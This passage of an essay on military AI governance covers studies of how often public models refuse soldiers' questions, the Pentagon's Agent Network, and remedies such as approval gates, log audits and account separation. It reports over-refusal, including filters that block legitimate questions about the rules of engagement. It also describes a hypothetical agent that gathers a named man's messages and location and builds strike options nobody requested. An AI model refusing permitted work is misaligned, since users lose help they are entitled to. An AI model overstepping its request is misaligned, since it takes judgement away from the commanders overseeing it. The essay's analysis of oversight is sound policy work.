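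### How often models refuse military questions

FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, measured one of those errors. US Army veterans wrote 221 questions that soldiers might realistically and commonly ask and that a model was likely to refuse. Soldiers may need to understand how terrorists operate, for example, in order to defend against them. The researchers put the questions to 31 public models, checked the answers for phrases typical of a refusal, and had another model classify the answers that contained one. Some of the results were:

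| Model | Refused | Answered |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT 5.2 | 95.2% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 83.3% | 16.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.3% | 38.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 45.1% | 39.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 41.6% | 58.1% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 25.8% | 66.7% |

The remaining answers were mostly evasive or blank. The researchers attribute the blanks, which made up 12.8% of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's results, to filters outside the model.

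These rates have little to do with the companies' contracts. OpenAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes, yet its public model refused almost everything. Anthropic insisted on two limits, and its models refused much less. Grok 4.1 Fast refused twice as often when it reasoned before answering, although xAI's policy was presumably the same in both cases. Refusals seem to depend more on how a company trained and configured a particular model than on what the company meant to prohibit.

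The figures come from researchers at EdgeRunner AI, which makes military models and argues that such models should never refuse. They chose questions likely to trigger refusals, so a soldier's average request would be refused much less often. They also tested public models, not the versions that companies adapt for governments, and providers have since replaced many of these models. The company does not appear to have released the veterans' questions, so it is hard for outsiders to judge how many a cautious provider should answer.

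Refusals were rare, by contrast, in a gentler test. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) asked 21 models 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, the rules of engagement and military ethics. One question asks what limits an attack that would probably kill 15 civilians. The correct answer is that the expected harm must not be excessive compared with the military advantage, and that the attackers must take feasible precautions. The researchers had removed violent content from the questions by hand, and choosing a multiple-choice answer is a smaller commitment than writing out advice.

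The few refusals still tended to involve questions where an answer matters, such as when soldiers may attack or how they must treat detainees. Johns and colleagues found that words like "engage" and "hostile intent" seemed to set off filters in some models. A soldier who asks when the rules forbid shooting could get no answer because the question mentions shooting.

Neither test measured the opposite error, in which a model helps with a harmless-looking step towards a strike it would refuse to plan. A model that refuses 95% of blunt military questions might still translate the intercepted call, find the old mill and summarise Karim's habits. Adding more forbidden words to a filter would block more legitimate requests without catching any of these three.

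### When one agent does the whole job

An AI agent is a model that works towards a goal by itself, choosing tools and next steps. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a set of agents for commanders in the Pacific, Latin America and Europe, built partly on Palantir's software. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders "within seconds". The department also says they do not autonomously select or strike targets.

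*What is Human in Judgment* (2026) describes most military decision-support AI as still in research and development, although some is in use. No public account shows Agent Network taking a target from an intercept to a nomination, but its design makes it possible to imagine an agent doing the staff's work in Karim's case.

An officer types, "Find out who is moving rockets in this valley and give me options for stopping them." The agent collects the night's intercepts, translates the voice message, retrieves the eleven earlier ones, identifies the old mill as the likely meeting place and checks it against satellite photographs. It then offers a patrol, a surveillance drone flight and a strike, with a file attached to each. Nobody asked for Karim's messages or his location. In the original version, several people had to request the next step, and each could have reconsidered before doing so.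 Here the officer only makes the initial request and chooses from the options.

Having fewer people involved also means fewer chances to catch a mistake. Suppose the model mistranslates "crates" as "trucks", and each of four people handling the case has a 30% chance of noticing. The error would get past all four about 24% of the time. If only the last person remained, it would get through 70% of the time. The real difference may be smaller, since later readers rarely listen to the original recording.

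Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain*, argues that the number of checks is not the only problem. Armed forces are drawn to agents because agents take the initiative, interpret messy information, break a goal into smaller ones and remember earlier work, but all four abilities move judgement away from people. In the valley, the agent would decide that the trucks were probably for rockets, not cigarettes, and that "stopping them" meant finding the man who arranges transport. If it remembered an earlier launch site at a mill, it might also accept weaker evidence this time.

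A person would still approve the strike, but Davidovic doubts this is enough. Suppose a police officer tells a prosecutor about a suspect's gun but leaves out the suspect's alibi. The prosecutor signs the charges, but the officer's omission explains the wrongful prosecution. Similarly, a commander who sees only the evidence an agent selected is judging the case the agent put together.

Commanders have always depended on staff to select evidence, so the comparison may apply equally to human analysts. The best reply is that a commander can ask an analyst why a report is missing, and a superior can discipline the analyst for leaving it out. Davidovic considers a ban on such agents for intelligence analysis unrealistic and recommends, among other things, controls that don't depend on a language model's interpretation. For example, ordinary code could pause the agent before it looks up a named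 person's location and wait for someone to approve that step.

Agents may make this work easier to review, because a single run puts the intercept, the search, the location and the target file in one log. A reviewer no longer has to connect requests from four accounts to see where the work was heading. On a classified network, though, a provider would need the government's permission to read that log.

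Responsibility is harder to assign. Anthropic's policy makes users responsible for what their agents do through tools and connected systems. This makes sense when a company's agent sends spam, but it would also make the officer in the valley responsible for a search he never requested and might not know about.

### What each remedy would catch

A list of approved uses is the easiest remedy to write. A contract could allow translation, summaries and map searches, but forbid using a model to add names to a target list. Software can then block any use that isn't on the approved list, which works well when the forbidden task looks different from the permitted ones. But it would still let a model translate the intercepted call, because translation is approved whether or not a strike is pending. Somebody would also have to keep the list up to date. Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the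 Record*, told Congress in May that the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform had already deployed more than 60,000 agents.

Requiring extra approval for searches about named people has a better record, at least at the FBI. Before searching Section 702 data for an American, FBI staff must write down specific facts that justify the search and get a lawyer's approval. They must enter the lawyer's name and the date before the search can proceed. The bureau's deputy director must approve searches concerning politicians or journalists. Searches for religious organisations need a lawyer's approval, so a similar rule for purchased data would have required the analyst who asked about the mosque in Tulsa to get that approval first.

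An FBI auditor and a Justice Department lawyer then review each search that the bureau has identified as concerning an American. In the first year after the 2024 law, 98.66% of these searches followed the rules. At the 2025 rate of 7,413 searches a year, about 99 would break them. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General found that most of the violations were administrative mistakes such as typing errors, but cautioned that one good year doesn't prove the problem is over.

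The procedure takes up lawyers' time, and officials told the inspector general they feared it was also leading staff to avoid searches they ought to run. The Justice Department heard that some staff were reading through the data by hand instead, which is slower and may expose more people's messages. PCLOB takes the danger seriously and describes a 2023 case in which searches helped the FBI disrupt a possible attack on American infrastructure less than a month after it identified the suspect. But the evidence that the rules have made the FBI miss threats is anecdotal, and nobody has systematically studied why the number of searches fell.

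A military command could find enough staff to do something similar for targets. At the Iran campaign's average of 342 targets a day, three half-hour reviews of each would take 513 hours a day, or about 43 people on 12-hour shifts. The delay would be harder to accept than the staffing. FBI staff can skip prior approval when a search might help avert a threat to life, and in a war almost every search could qualify for that exception. A military approval rule would also have to cover foreigners, whom the FBI's rule does not protect, and searches that don't name a person but find one.

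If auditors with security clearances can read the logs, they can find problems that the other remedies miss, such as four routine requests that led to one target file, or an analyst's false stated reason. They can check a random sample instead of reading everything. If 1% of searches are improper, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. If only one search in 10,000 is improper, the chance falls to 3%, so sampling is much better at finding habitual misuse than a single abuse. For rare but serious cases, auditors would do better to start from the strikes and work backwards through the logs.

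Agents make the job larger. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) reports that a Pentagon official described keeping track of how every agent performs as a major challenge, and it calls governing them all nearly impossible. Checking a sample looks more manageable. If 60,000 agents each ran ten times a day and auditors checked one run in a thousand, they would have 600 runs to read a day. At 20 minutes each, that would take 25 people working eight-hour days. Most of the agents probably do office work, so the auditors could concentrate on those connected to intelligence or targeting systems.

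The main obstacle may be finding auditors. The FBI's internal audit office consistently had more than a dozen vacancies, and its head resigned in April 2025 after the bureau decided to fold the office into another division. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that the Pentagon fund data and evaluation teams at the combatant commands to support AI development. Such teams could build the logs, but auditors should answer to someone other than the commander whose strikes they review, and even good auditors usually do their work after the strike.

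The remaining option is to give targeting units separate accounts and block analysts' tools from accessing target lists. An AI agent would have to stop at that boundary, and a person would have to transfer any report across it. The transfer would create a record of when analysis became targeting support, which can't be reliably identified with a list or a filter.

The Pentagon is moving in the opposite direction. Stanley reported that his office was removing barriers between data held under Title 10, which governs the US armed forces, and Title 50, which covers intelligence. He said his team had also added new sources of intercepted signals to Maven and met Central Command's requests for commercial data within 24 hours. Keeping data separate can also lead to deaths. Before the strike on the school in Minab, an analyst's note that the site had changed reportedly never reached the target database.

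That is a reason for separation in one direction only. Evidence that a building is a school should reach the targeting unit automatically and block the nomination until somebody has dealt with it. Anything that adds a person or place to the target list, or moves it higher, should wait for a named officer to transfer it. This would slow the creation of targets but not the discovery of mistakes.
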